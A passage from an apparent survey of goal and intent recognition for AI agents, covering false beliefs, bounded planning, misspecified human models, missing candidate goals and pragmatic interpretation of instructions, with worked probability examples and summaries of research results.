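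An agent could get a similar effect by inferring β together with the goal. In the two-goal example, suppose the agent initially considers β = 1 and β = 0.1 equally likely. The probability of goal A then starts at 64 percent and drops to 54 percent after the circle, even with the original formula. A person who cares little about distance is far more likely to walk in a circle, so the agent gives more weight to the lower β, which makes the earlier steps weaker evidence.

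The rationality measure also reflects a person's earlier behavior. If an office worker wanders around for ten minutes and then walks straight to the printer, the earlier wandering still lowers the measure. Masters and Sardina leave open how an agent should regain confidence once a person is acting rationally again.

### A good plan built on a false belief

A recognizer should become less confident about a person's goal when the person wanders, but often shouldn't when the person is mistaken. Suppose somebody wants to know how their friend Kathy is feeling. They believe she is in the hospital, so they look up the hospital's number to call and ask for her room. But Kathy has already gone home. A planner that starts from the true state of the world won't use the hospital's number in a plan to reach Kathy, so a recognizer built on it will lower the probability of that goal and may rank another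 higher, such as speaking to a nurse. A human listener would still know what the caller wants and would say that Kathy has been discharged.

In *A Model of Plan Inference* (1986), Pollack criticized earlier recognition programs for assuming that the speaker and hearer have the same beliefs about what actions do. Perrault and Allen's approach, for instance, used one set of rules about actions and in effect attributed it to both. Pollack instead defined a plan as something in a person's mind. People have a plan if they believe, correctly or not, that they can carry out certain actions and that those actions will achieve their goal, and if they intend to do them for that reason.

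A helpful answer then depends on which belief is false. In Pollack's main example, a person wants to stop Tom from reading their mail file and asks how to set its permissions so that only faculty members can read it. Several things could be wrong:

- The system may have no such setting. The helper should say so and suggest another way to protect the file, such as moving it to a directory with a password.
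- Tom may be the system manager, whom file permissions don't restrict. If the person doesn't know Tom's job, the helper should mention it. If the person knows Tom's job but thinks that permissions apply to everybody, the helper should correct that instead.
- Tom may be a faculty member, and the person may know it. In that case the helper cannot see why anyone would expect the plan to work. Pollack calls such a request incoherent, and the sensible reply is to ask what the person means.

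Pollack's demonstration program, SPIRIT, looks for a belief that would explain the request. It can attribute its own beliefs to the person, or a version of them with one condition missing. For example, SPIRIT's beliefs include the rule that a faculty-only setting keeps out everyone except faculty and the system manager, and it can attribute to the person the same rule without the exception for the manager. *Ascribing Plans to Agents* (Konolige and Pollack, 1989) presents a formal system for arguing that one such interpretation is better than another. Like SPIRIT, it does not assume that the person's plan is correct.

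Planning-based scoring could handle false beliefs in a similar way. The agent would list pairs of goals and beliefs and, for each pair, run the planner from the world as the person believes it to be. Looking up the hospital's number is an efficient step for someone who wants to reach Kathy and thinks she is there, so that pair would score well. This requires more planning, since ten goals and five possible beliefs make 50 pairs. The agent also needs a prior for each belief, because almost any action can look sensible under some false belief.

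SPIRIT assumes that its own beliefs are complete and correct. Pollack considers this reasonable for a program that answers questions about a mail system, but says that more general conversational systems must drop the assumption. An agent that follows instructions must drop it too. If a worker tells the agent to use a printer that the agent believes is jammed, the worker may have forgotten about the jam or may have just cleared it.

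### Mistaken requests to language models

Requests to AI agents often rest on mistakes. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, examined real coding sessions and judged about 47 percent of the instructions to be incomplete or incorrect for the underlying task. The agents recognized the problem and adjusted their actions in only 19.1 percent of those cases. In most of the others, they followed the instruction literally or only asked for clarification. In one example from the paper, a user sees an error message about a missing Python module and tells the agent to reinstall the package. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different Python environment, so reinstalling doesn't help and the agent needs to switch environments.

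Ruan and colleagues built 390 test cases in which a user asks for something because of a false belief. Telling models to infer the user's beliefs and background and use them in the solution usually improved the solutions, by an average of 13 points for GPT-5.6-Sol and 12 for Qwen3.8-27B. This suggests that the models could often work out the mistake but did not do so when simply asked to help. However, every test case contains a false belief, so the tests do not measure whether the same prompt does harm when the user's beliefs are correct.

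*XYBench* (Yerukola, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) examines mistaken beliefs about methods. Someone who asks how to drive a screw with a hammer presumably wants to fasten two things together and would do better with a screwdriver. On questions from Stack Overflow and related sites, the five models tested identified the misconception in at most 63 percent of their answers, compared with 79 to 90 percent for human answers. When told what the user really wanted, the models emphasized that goal more but still identified the mistake less often than human answers did.

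The comparison with people is somewhat unfair, because the researchers used the human answers to determine what each asker needed. They also removed questions for which a literal answer would have been more helpful, so the benchmark cannot measure how often a model would wrongly correct a person who had good reasons for the request. Even mistaken askers may want their question answered as asked. On Stack Overflow, 66 percent of the answers that askers accepted included a solution to the request as stated, compared with 58 percent of the answers with the most votes.

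### People who stop planning too early

A person with true beliefs can also fail by not thinking far enough ahead. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, study a maze with doors, keys and three gems, in which each key opens only one door. In one case, the person wants the blue gem, which is behind more than one door. They use their only key on the first door, which brings them closer to the gem but leaves them stuck. They should have collected two other keys first.

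Ramírez and Geffner's formula cannot explain this failure. No plan that begins with these moves reaches the blue gem, so the cost of such a plan is infinite. The likelihood is therefore zero, and the formula rules out the true goal when the person could most use help.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use *inverse planning*, which infers goals by working out which goal would lead a roughly rational planner to act as observed. Their planner has a limited search budget. It considers a random number of possible future states, chooses the most promising path found so far, follows it, and plans again when the path runs out or something unexpected happens. Such a planner can easily make the mistake of unlocking the first door, because doing so looks like progress and the search may stop before it reaches the dead end.

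Their recognizer works backward from this model:

1. It generates many guesses, each made up of a goal and a partial plan that a limited planner might form.
2. When the person acts, it gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the action and less to the rest.
3. When the plan in a guess runs out, it extends the plan with another limited search.
4. It adds up the weights of all guesses with the same goal, which gives an approximate posterior for that goal.

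The researchers compared the new method's results with the judgments of eight people who watched ten walks through the maze, six of them inefficient or unsuccessful. The results had a correlation of 0.89 with the average human judgment. The correlation was only 0.51 for a standard alternative, which assumes that people know the best plan but choose individual actions with some randomness. The difference is clearest when a walker turns back to fetch a second key that only the blue gem requires. The human judges and the new method then switched to the blue gem as the likely goal, while the alternative still favored the yellow one because it treats a step backward as a random slip.

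On walks by five real people, the new method ranked the correct gem first 79 percent of the time after three quarters of the walk. In a block-stacking task with five possible words, the figure was 73 percent. The method did worse when simulated people planned differently from the model. In the maze, accuracy fell from 73 to 53 percent when they gave up searching sooner than the model assumed. In the block task, it fell from 87 to 43 percent when they used a cruder rule for judging progress.

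The model covers only errors that come from a short search. The planner in the maze knows where every key and door is, so none of its failures come from a false belief like the one about Kathy.

### Learning a person's habits from examples

An agent can learn from examples how people usually act, rather than guess why they depart from the best plan. Suppose a person's grocery store is northeast of home and their workplace is southeast. They can reach the store equally quickly by going north first or east first, but they always go north first because that route passes a park. If they set off to the east one morning, they are probably going to work. A recognizer that considers only distance would rate the two destinations as equally likely.

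*GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) collects recordings of a person pursuing each goal and trains a separate model to imitate the behavior for each one. To recognize a goal, it compares the person's latest actions with those each model predicts and picks the goal with the closest match. This step needs no planner.

Elhadad and colleagues recreated the park example in a small grid world. When 20 to 40 percent of the walk was visible, all three versions of GRAIL identified the goal perfectly. An older method, which learns efficient behavior for each goal by trial and error, had F1 scores between 0.3 and 0.5, where 1 is perfect. In another test, the walker made unnecessary turns before every action. With six goals and 30 percent of the walk visible, the older method scored 0.57 and the GRAIL versions scored between 0.77 and 0.84.

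When the walker took the shortest route, the older method did better than GRAIL in every comparison with two or four possible goals, but two of the three versions of GRAIL beat it with six. So if people act efficiently, assuming this can work better than learning their behavior from a few examples. The habits in the grid world were artificial and much more regular than most people's. Like landmark scores, GRAIL's scores are not probabilities.

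The method also requires recordings with known goals. An office agent might get these from past instructions, if workers told it afterward whether it had understood them. It would still have no examples for a new worker or an unusual request.

### What behavior cannot show on its own

GRAIL doesn't need to determine why the person goes through the park, but an agent that plans their route sometimes does. Suppose roadwork makes the park route ten minutes longer. If the person goes that way out of habit, the agent should choose the other road, but if they enjoy the trees, it should perhaps accept the delay.

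Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behavior alone cannot determine what a person wants. They model a person as a *reward function* R, which gives a number for how much the person wants each action in each situation, and a *planner* p, which turns those wants into behavior and contains all of the person's biases and errors. An observer sees only the resulting behavior, p(R). For any behavior and any reward function, some planner would produce that behavior from that reward function.

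Applied to the worker who asks for twelve copies of the budget, the theorem allows explanations such as these:

- The worker wants people to have the budget at the meeting and is fairly good at arranging it.
- The worker wants people *not* to have the budget and is so bad at planning that everything they do has the opposite effect.
- The worker wants nothing and would act this way regardless.
- The worker's only wish is to perform exactly these actions, and they do so perfectly.

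All of these explanations predict the same behavior in every situation, so the agent cannot choose among them by watching the worker for longer. Asking the worker does not solve this either, at least in theory, because the worker's answer is also behavior. To learn from it, the agent has to assume that the worker is able and willing to describe their own wishes.

Armstrong and Mindermann find that the strange explanations are hardly more complicated than the sensible one, so one can't reject them as too complicated, as one normally would. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Every explanation has to contain enough information to generate the worker's behavior, and saying that the worker wants nothing, or wants only these exact actions, requires hardly any more than that. The worker who plans backward is the sensible worker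 with two minus signs added, one for the wants and one for the planning, so these two explanations are about equally long.

The sensible explanation needs much more information because it must specify where and by how much the person falls short of their own goals. For instance, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete account of a person would include many such facts. A preference for short explanations therefore favors some of the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue this last point informally and present it as a conjecture. Their other results about complexity depend on choosing a reasonable programming language.

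A goal recognizer avoids the problem by starting with a list of plausible goals and assuming that people prefer more efficient plans. Giving β a negative value in the scoring formula would describe a person who prefers less efficient plans, and the same steps would then count as evidence for the goals they now count against. The steps don't show which sign is right, so the designer chooses it when writing the formula.

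Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and think a few of them, combined with enough data, may suffice. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgments often agree, so they must share some such assumptions. But the agreement has limits. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior differently, and in which people's statements of their own values changed with the order of the questions. An agent should probably be more confident that a worker wants the budget to reach the meeting than that the worker's preference for paper copies is a mistake.

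### How much damage a wrong model can do

If assumptions are unavoidable, we need to know how accurate they must be. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with various biases and tried to infer what they wanted. Assuming by default that people are rational apart from random noise hurt the results much more than the choice of bias did. In one example, a short-sighted person goes to one reward because another is too far ahead for them to notice. An observer who assumes the person considered both will conclude that the chosen reward is worth nearly as much as the other, when it may be worth far less.

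*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that, in the worst case, a small error in the model of the person can cause a large error in the inferred goal. Suppose a person sets a dial somewhere between 0 and 1, and an observer sees one setting. The observer's model of people is almost perfect, but people with a certain extreme goal are a billion times more likely than it predicts to choose a setting within a tiny range around the one observed. The range is so narrow that this error almost never matters, but it completely changes the interpretation of this one observation.

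Hong and colleagues prove that when actions can vary continuously, as on a dial, such a quirk is possible for any model and any set of observations, however small the model's overall error. They consider it unlikely in practice because it has to coincide exactly with the observed actions.

They also prove a more encouraging result under an extra condition. Roughly, as a person comes to want something more, an action that has become less attractive must not become attractive again. If someone already prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla, making the chocolate better should not send them back to vanilla. Under this condition:

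average squared error in the inferred goal ≤ (2 / c) × average error in the model of the person

The constant c is larger when changing the goal changes the person's behavior more. If people act almost identically for two goals, c is small, and even a slightly wrong model may lead to inferring the wrong goal. The condition doesn't always hold, even though it seems natural. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates it.

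The result also applies to people with false beliefs about what their actions will do. The bound on the error grows in proportion to how wrong the belief is, but the multiplier depends on how far ahead the person looks. If a reward counts for 1 percent less with each step of delay, the multiplier includes a factor of 10,000. The bound is therefore weak for long plans, although the errors in the simulations were much smaller than the bound.

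Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways. An observer who took them for skilled pilots would probably have guessed that the pad was closer to the middle than it was. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players and mixed it in increasing proportions into a model of a near-perfect pilot. As the mixture became more like the players, the inferred position of the pad became more accurate, with no sudden large errors.

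This is good evidence that better models of people lead to better guesses about their goals, but each change in the experiment moved the model toward behavior the researchers had already recorded. A designer who adjusts a model without such a target may make it worse. The error in the theorem also compares what people do when they have a particular goal with what the model predicts for that goal, so measuring it requires cases where the goal is known. The researchers knew where the landing pad was, but an agent with a new instruction doesn't know the goal and can check its model of the worker only against earlier instructions whose purpose later became clear.

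## When the person's real goal is not among the candidates

An agent can accurately model how people wander, forget and misjudge, and still pick the wrong goal because the right one isn't on its list. Its probabilities may then look as convincing as they would if the right goal were included.

### Why a closed list hides a missing goal

Suppose an office agent knows three equally likely reasons for printing the budget: to hand it out at a meeting, to file it, or to mail it to the auditor. A worker prints a single page of the budget at poster size. The likelihood of this is about 0.01 if the worker is preparing for a meeting, and about 0.001 if the worker is filing the budget or mailing it.

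None of the three goals explains the poster well. But Bayes' rule divides each result by the sum of all the results, so the probability of a meeting is 0.010 / 0.012, or about 83 percent. The agent would get the same 83 percent if the likelihoods were 0.50, 0.05 and 0.05, which would make a meeting a good explanation. The division keeps the ratios between the goals but removes any information about how well each one fits. The agent has therefore calculated the probability of a meeting given that the goal is one of the three.

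To drop that condition, the agent can add a fourth candidate, "something else". Suppose it gives this candidate a prior of 0.1 and a likelihood of 0.05, which leaves a prior of 0.3 for each of the others:

| Goal | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting | 0.3 | 0.010 | 0.0030 | 34.9% |
| Filing | 0.3 | 0.001 | 0.0003 | 3.5% |
| Auditor | 0.3 | 0.001 | 0.0003 | 3.5% |
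| Something else | 0.1 | 0.050 | 0.0050 | 58.1% |

The meeting is still ten times as likely as filing, but the agent now has a reason to ask what the poster is for.

The result depends heavily on the two new numbers. The prior of 0.1 assumes the list covers nine out of ten reasons for printing the budget. The likelihood of 0.05 assumes one in 20 people with an unlisted reason would print a poster. A planner can't calculate this likelihood because it needs a specific goal to plan for, and the likelihood for "something else" is an average over every goal the designer didn't think of. If one unlisted goal in ten leads people to print a poster half the time and the others never do, the average is 0.05. If only one in 100 does, the average is 0.005, and the probability of a meeting goes back up to 73 percent.

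The likelihood of "something else" also has to fall as the agent observes more steps. Suppose a person takes each observed step with probability 0.5 under their true goal. After ten steps, the likelihood of that goal is about 0.001, so "something else" would win if its likelihood stayed at 0.05. One solution is to assume that people with an unlisted goal choose each step at random. If four steps are always possible, the likelihood of "something else" after ten steps is about one in a million, and it wins only when the listed goals predict the person's behavior worse than chance does.

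*Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) shows the closed-list error in a simulated robot arm. In *shared autonomy*, a person steers a robot while the robot adds movements to help. This robot had two possible goals for the person, and the researchers fed it the best route to a third. Neither goal fit the route well, but one fit better than the other, and its probability quickly rose to 1. If the robot's share of control had depended on that probability, the person would have had no control left.

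*SARI* (2022) gives a household example. A person steers an assistive arm toward the fridge door, but opening the fridge isn't one of the arm's known tasks. Existing systems treat the movement as a mistake and pull the arm toward a known task.

### What goal recognition usually takes for granted

The closed list is part of how researchers define the problem. *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* (2024) points out that Ramírez and Geffner's definition requires the list to contain the goal that explains the observations. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* uses a similar definition. Elhadad and colleagues call a closed, known set of goals the standard formulation in much of the field, and add that recognizing goals outside it would require further tools for detecting novelty and discovering goals.

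Other assumptions are just as common. *What's the Context?* (Masters and Vered, 2021) reviews about a decade of planning-based goal recognition and identifies 20 assumptions, many of which researchers leave unstated. By default, researchers assume that the person has one goal and keeps it throughout. They also assume that the person and the observer share the same model of the world, including the cost of each action, and that the observer is competent, meaning it is aware of everything it has observed and can reason about it at least as well as the person can.

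These defaults suit an office agent poorly. A worker may start printing for a meeting and then learn that it has moved online. The worker's steps before and after learning this don't fit any single goal, so a change of mind can look the same as a goal missing from the candidates. Masters and Vered found only one line of work, by Baker and colleagues, that explicitly handles changing goals. A shared model lets the observer ask what it would be trying to achieve if it acted as the person does, but an agent that can rename 500 files in a second may misjudge why a worker renamed only six. A competent observer can still lack the right candidate, because competence here covers only what it sees and how well it reasons.

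The closed list is not among the 20 assumptions. Masters and Vered mention it only near the end, where they suggest topics for future research.

Researchers have relaxed a related assumption, that the observer knows exactly what each action requires and does. Pereira and Meneguzzi (2018), in *Heuristic Approaches for Goal Recognition in Incomplete Domain Models*, let the designer mark some preconditions and effects as merely possible. An agent watching a cook, for example, may not know whether lighting the gas burner requires pressing a spark button. Each mark doubles the number of possible versions of the domain, so ten marks give 1,024. The agent may not know which version is right, but the problem definition still guarantees that the correct goal is among the candidates. Pereira (2020), in *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models*, extended the work to models learned from data and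 kept this guarantee.

### Noticing that nothing fits

An agent can suspect that the person's goal is missing from its candidates without knowing what that goal is. If the person looks irrational under every candidate, either the person is acting oddly or the list is incomplete. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) uses the rationality parameter β to detect this. The robot infers β together with the goal instead of using a value fixed in advance.

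In their experiments, people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot assumed that they might care about three things: moving efficiently, keeping the cup close to the table, and keeping it away from the laptop. Its candidates were 19 ways of weighting these concerns, each paired with nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. For each pair, it compared the person's route with 1,500 other routes:

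P(route | goal, β) = exp(−β × cost of the route) / sum of exp(−β × cost) over the 1,500 routes

A route's cost depends on the goal. A higher β favors lower-cost routes more strongly, so a high β fits the person's behavior better when their route is among the best for some candidate goal, and a low β does when the route is not especially good for any of them.

When 12 people tried to protect the laptop, the robot inferred the right weighting, with a high β, from ten of their routes. Then 12 people tried to keep the coffee away from their own bodies, a goal that was not among the robot's candidates. The robot's probabilities spread almost evenly over all 19 weightings and were concentrated on the lowest values of β. This pattern is a sign that the real goal is missing, which the closed list in the poster example doesn't provide.

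Zurek and colleagues turned the idea into a rule for how much to help. For each known goal, their robot estimates β from the effort the person has wasted:

β ≈ (number of steps × number of controls) / (2 × wasted cost)

The wasted effort is the effort spent so far, plus the least effort needed to finish from here, minus the least effort needed for the whole task. Dividing it by the number of steps matters because even a good operator wastes a little effort with every movement. The person has full control when β for the most likely goal is 1 or less. Above that, their share is 1/β, so at β = 4 the person has a quarter of the control and the robot has the rest.

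Eleven people tried this method in a simulation. On tasks the robot didn't know, they made smaller errors and pressed fewer keys than with a standard method, and did about as well as with no help. The standard method pulled some of them to the wrong place and kept them from pouring out a cup, but it still scored well on the researchers' measure of efficient movement because its path was smooth. The new method also let the robot add to its list of known tasks. Each person demonstrated the unknown tasks five times, and the robot learned a cost function from the demonstrations. People then needed much less effort on the pouring task than without help.

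Masters and Sardina's rationality measure also treats wasted effort as a warning, but it only makes the agent less sure which listed goal is right, whereas here the agent concludes that the goal may not be on the list. The evidence often supports either conclusion. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a missing goal from a wrong model of the person. In one of their tests, people were supposed to keep the cup close to the table. The best route under the robot's formula lowers the cup to table height at once, but most people lowered it gradually, so a single demonstration looked poor even under the correct goal. Zurek and colleagues likewise warn that a very erratic operator with a known goal may seem to be doing something new.

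The system should give an erratic operator more help but interfere less with a person whose goal is unlisted. Handing back control is an easy compromise when the person is holding the joystick. An agent working alone on an instruction has nobody to hand control to, so it has to stop or ask.

Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working with a person stop and ask when it can't explain a correction. Alternatively, it can ignore the correction, though the person pushing on its arm may then see it as disobedient. The researchers tested the second option with 12 people, some of whose corrections were meant to keep a cup upright, although the robot could reason only about the cup's distance from the table. With a standard method, the robot treated each push as information about distance and changed the wrong part of its behavior. With the new method, it mostly kept to its plan, and participants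 reported fewer unwanted changes. But they did not rate the new method as better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted, which makes sense, since the robot still could not reason about whether the cup was upright.

### Conditions the person never mentions

A robot can't detect a missing goal from poor fit if one of the listed goals happens to fit the person's behavior well. In another test, Bobu and colleagues changed where people sat and again asked them to keep the coffee away from their bodies. Some of the routes now happened to avoid the laptop too, and the robot became confident that the goal was to avoid the laptop. It might then carry hot coffee right past the person if somebody moved the laptop.

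Ordinary instructions often have this problem. Suppose a worker writes, "Clear out the drafts folder, we're running out of space." The folder also contains the only scan of a signed contract, which somebody saved there by mistake. The worker wants to free up space and keep the contract. If the agent's candidate is just "free up space", it leaves out part of the goal. Yet this candidate explains the instruction perfectly, so β would be high and "something else" would get little probability.

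The missing part of the goal affects which plan the agent chooses. Deleting the folder takes one action, while checking each file first takes hundreds, so a planner given only the goal of freeing up space will delete the folder. The designer can't solve this by listing every version of the goal. If 20 conditions might or might not matter to the worker, the goal of freeing up space has 2^20 versions, over a million.

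Enough behavior can reveal a hidden condition that a one-line instruction gives no evidence of. If the worker had started the cleanup by hand, opening each file before deleting it, the extra effort would suggest that they cared about more than space.

### Mistakes about what the person could have chosen

Suppose the worker has deleted 30 drafts by hand and left two, then asks the agent to finish. The worker may want to keep those two, or may never have scrolled down far enough to see them. The goal an agent should infer from a choice depends on which options the person was choosing from, and the agent can be wrong about those options even if its list of goals is complete.

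Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, illustrate this with a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging. A cheaper bag with more peanuts is on the same shelf, but the shopper doesn't notice it. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both bags will infer a taste for flashy packaging and high prices. The mistake enters through the likelihood:

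P(choice | goal, options) = exp(β × value of the choice) / sum of exp(β × value) over the options

Suppose the robot considers two kinds of shopper equally likely, one who likes flashy packaging and one who wants good value, and each values their preferred bag 2 points more than the other bag. With β = 1, the shopper who likes flashy packaging buys the flashy bag 88 percent of the time and the one who wants good value buys it 12 percent of the time. Seeing someone buy the flashy bag therefore raises the robot's probability that they like flashy packaging from 50 to 88 percent. If the shopper saw only one bag, both kinds would have bought it, and the probability should stay at 50 percent.

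Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors in small grid worlds, where a person demonstrates a route to a goal square across terrain that includes lava. They drew at random the routes available to the person and the routes that the robot assumed were available. They then measured *regret*, meaning how much worse the robot did than it would have done if it had known the person's real options. The average regret depended on the kind of error and on whether the best route in either set was available to the person:

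| The robot's error | Best route available to the person | Best route not available |
|---|---|---|
| It leaves out routes the person had | 0.04 | cannot occur |
| It adds routes the person didn't have | −0.04 | 0.228 |
| It does both | −0.001 | 2.059 |

A negative number means that the error helped. The first two figures in the middle column are the same size with opposite signs, as Freedman and colleagues prove they must be if the person would choose the same route from either set. In that case, swapping the robot's set with the person's turns a harmful error into an equally helpful one. When every pair of sets is as likely as its swapped version, the errors cancel out on average.

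Having the wrong set of options is "harmless" only on average. Leaving out options tended to make the robot overconfident, and adding options tended to make it underconfident. The difference matters for an agent that uses its confidence to decide whether to ask a question, even if regret averages out to zero.

The severe case is in the bottom right corner of the table, where regret reached 24.7 in one run. For example, the person has only two routes, both bad, and picks the one with slightly less lava. The robot doesn't know about the worse route and wrongly believes that several shorter routes with less lava were available. As far as it can tell, the person chose the worst route, so it infers that the person likes lava and long walks, when in fact the person dislikes both.

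Freedman and colleagues suggest erring on the side of assuming that the person had many options, since this makes the severe case less likely, but their results show that this assumption isn't safe either. In a separate test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal square, while the robot also considered a route that avoided the lava and ended elsewhere. This extra route led to a regret of 0.666. An agent can make the same kind of mistake when a worker's software offers only "delete all" and "keep all". If the disk is full and the worker clicks "delete all", an agent that thinks the worker could have selected files one by one will conclude that the worker meant to delete the contract.

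These numbers come from artificial grids and mostly random sets of options, so they don't show how often each error occurs with real people. Freedman and colleagues also left out the easiest case to detect, in which the person does something the robot considered impossible. They recommend that the robot fall back on a safe default behavior in that case.

### Generating candidates as evidence arrives

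An agent can come up with candidates as it watches instead of starting with a complete list. The simplest source is the scene. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) describes a robot arm that uses a camera to find the objects in view and treats each possible manipulation as a candidate. In its user study, methods that relied on a fixed list failed when the list was wrong, and users became frustrated. With a camera, the robot can find a cup that nobody told it about, but the image doesn't show that the cup should stay upright.

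Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, study a more open-ended problem. Somebody stacks lettered blocks to spell a word, and the observer knows only that it is an English word of three to eight letters. Depending on the blocks, between 145 and 807 words are possible. Running a planner for every one of them is slow, and people presumably don't do anything like it. The new model extends the researchers' earlier one for the maze with keys and gems, and repeats these steps after every action:

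1. It looks at the letters stacked so far and proposes a few words that would complete them, using statistics about which letters tend to go together.
2. It runs a limited planner for each new word and checks how well the word explains all the actions up to that point.
3. It divides each new word's score by the probability of proposing that word, so that words that come to mind easily don't get an unfair advantage.
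4. It updates the scores of its earlier guesses in light of the latest action.
5. It draws a small number of guesses to keep, favoring those with high scores.

For example, suppose the person puts I on top of N and K, and the model proposes "pink", as it may. If the person then puts T on top of P, "pink" still completes the letters I, N and K, but somebody who wanted to spell it would be unlikely to cover the P. The second step therefore lowers the score of "pink", and the model will probably drop it.

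The researchers compared the model with 100 people, who each watched 8 of 16 such scenarios and could add or remove guesses along the way. They measured similarity on a scale from 0 to 1, and two halves of the human group scored 0.44 against each other. The new model scored between 0.33 and 0.36, depending on how many guesses it kept, and did best with two. A model that considered every possible word scored 0.31, and one that completed letters without checking them against a planner scored 0.30 to 0.32. These differences are small, and the researchers had tuned the models' settings to match the same people's answers.

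The check against a planner also made the guesses more accurate. With a crude method of proposing words, the model gave the right word an average probability of about 7 percent without the check and 12 to 16 percent with it. With the best method, it reached 15 to 18 percent, similar to the model that considered everything. In some scenarios the first few moves pointed to a wrong word, and people were slower to drop their early guesses than the model was when it kept many guesses. An assistant that imitated people too closely might also be slow to drop a wrong guess.

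The method works only if the agent knows which subgoals tend to go together. Letter statistics provide this knowledge for words, but nothing as simple exists for office work, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope to extract it from language models. At any given moment, the agent also still considers only the candidates on its current list. If a model keeps two guesses and never generates the right word, two wrong words share all the probability. It would need a "something else" candidate or a check for poor fit as much as an agent with a fixed list does.

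In a conversation, the person can supply missing candidate goals. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes a shopping agent whose user first asks it to "buy cake ingredients", later specifies a vanilla cake for 12, and mentions only when asked that it must contain no dairy. After each exchange, the agent uses a language model to propose sets of goals and remove those that no longer apply. A condition such as "no dairy" becomes another goal in the set.

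The language model ranks the sets by comparing them two at a time, and each set's score is the share of its comparisons that it wins. The model can also judge both sets unlikely, which counts as a loss for both. So if every set is bad, they can all score low, which would be impossible if the scores were probabilities that had to add up to one.

Ma and colleagues tested the ranking separately on 30 multiple-choice questions. When the right answer was among 20 candidates, the pairwise method picked it every time. When the language model had to generate ten candidates itself, the method was right only 33 percent of the time, about as often as a language model asked directly for the answer (37 percent). The test is small and uses quiz questions rather than instructions, but the large drop suggests that finding the right candidate can be much harder than recognizing it on a list.

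## Scoring the words of an instruction against a shared plan

An agent that only watches has to wait until the person's steps distinguish between the goals on its list, whereas an instruction can do so at once. To use the instruction in Bayes' rule, the agent needs a likelihood for the words, P(words | goal). A planning program can calculate the effort of a walk to the printer, but it has no comparable calculation for a sentence, and the likelihood in the railway example was simply assumed.

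### How a listener learns from the choice of words

The *rational speech act model* supplies such probabilities by assuming that speakers choose words with a listener in mind. It starts with a listener who takes words literally, adds a speaker who anticipates that listener, and ends with a listener who reasons about that speaker:

- Literal listener: P₀(meaning | words) ∝ P(meaning) if the words fit the meaning, and 0 otherwise
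- Speaker: P(words | meaning) ∝ exp(α × [log P₀(meaning | words) − cost of the words])
- Pragmatic listener: P(meaning | words) ∝ P(words | meaning) × P(meaning)

The cost grows with the length of the sentence, so the speaker balances being understood against being brief. A higher α makes the speaker pick the best sentence more reliably, just as a higher rationality parameter β does for plans.

An example adapted from *Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) shows what the pragmatic listener gains. A coat and a book are on the sofa, and three more books lie around the room. The person could say "the coat", "the book" or "the one on the sofa" with equal effort. A literal listener who hears "the one on the sofa" assigns a 50 percent probability to the coat and 50 percent to the book on the sofa.

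With α = 2, the speaker's formula squares the literal listener's probabilities. For someone who wants the coat, "the coat" scores 1² = 1 and "the one on the sofa" scores 0.5² = 0.25, so they choose the sofa phrase only 20 percent of the time. For someone who wants the book on the sofa, "the book" scores 0.25² = 0.0625 because it could mean any of four books, and "the one on the sofa" again scores 0.25, so they choose the sofa phrase 80 percent of the time. If the two objects were equally likely beforehand, a pragmatic listener who hears "the one on the sofa" gives the book a probability of 80 percent, because a person who wanted the coat would probably have said "the coat".

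### A speaker who plans for two

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) connects this idea to plans through a method called *cooperative language-guided inverse plan search*, or CLIPS. Its main test setting is a cooperative version of the maze with doors, keys and gems. The person wants one of four gems. A robot can fetch keys, hand them over and unlock doors, but it cannot pick up gems. As before, each key works only once and only on a door of the same color.

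CLIPS assumes that the person has a *joint plan* in mind, which covers the robot's steps as well as their own, and that an instruction is a short summary of it. To find out how well a sentence fits a candidate gem, the agent works through these steps:

1. A planner computes how the person and the robot could reach the gem together at low cost. The person follows this plan only approximately, and the agent infers β along with the goal.
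2. The agent runs the plan forward and keeps the steps that people would bother to mention. In the maze, these are picking up keys, handing them over and unlocking doors, but not walking.
3. It considers every small set of these steps, up to three at a time, as the possible content of an instruction. One such set is "the robot hands the person a red key", which includes the key's color but not which key it is.
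4. A language model that has seen 18 examples of such contents paired with sentences gives the probability of the person's actual words for each set.

Adding up the results gives the score for the words:

P(words | plan) = sum over contents of P(content | plan) × P(words | content)

The agent then combines this score with the person's movements:

P(goal, plan | actions, words) ∝ P(goal) × P(plan | goal) × P(actions | plan) × P(words | plan)

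Zhi-Xuan and colleagues infer the goal with the planner and Bayes' rule, and use the language model only to rate how naturally a sentence expresses certain steps. They used models that OpenAI had not tuned to follow instructions, because such tuning can make a model's probabilities overconfident.

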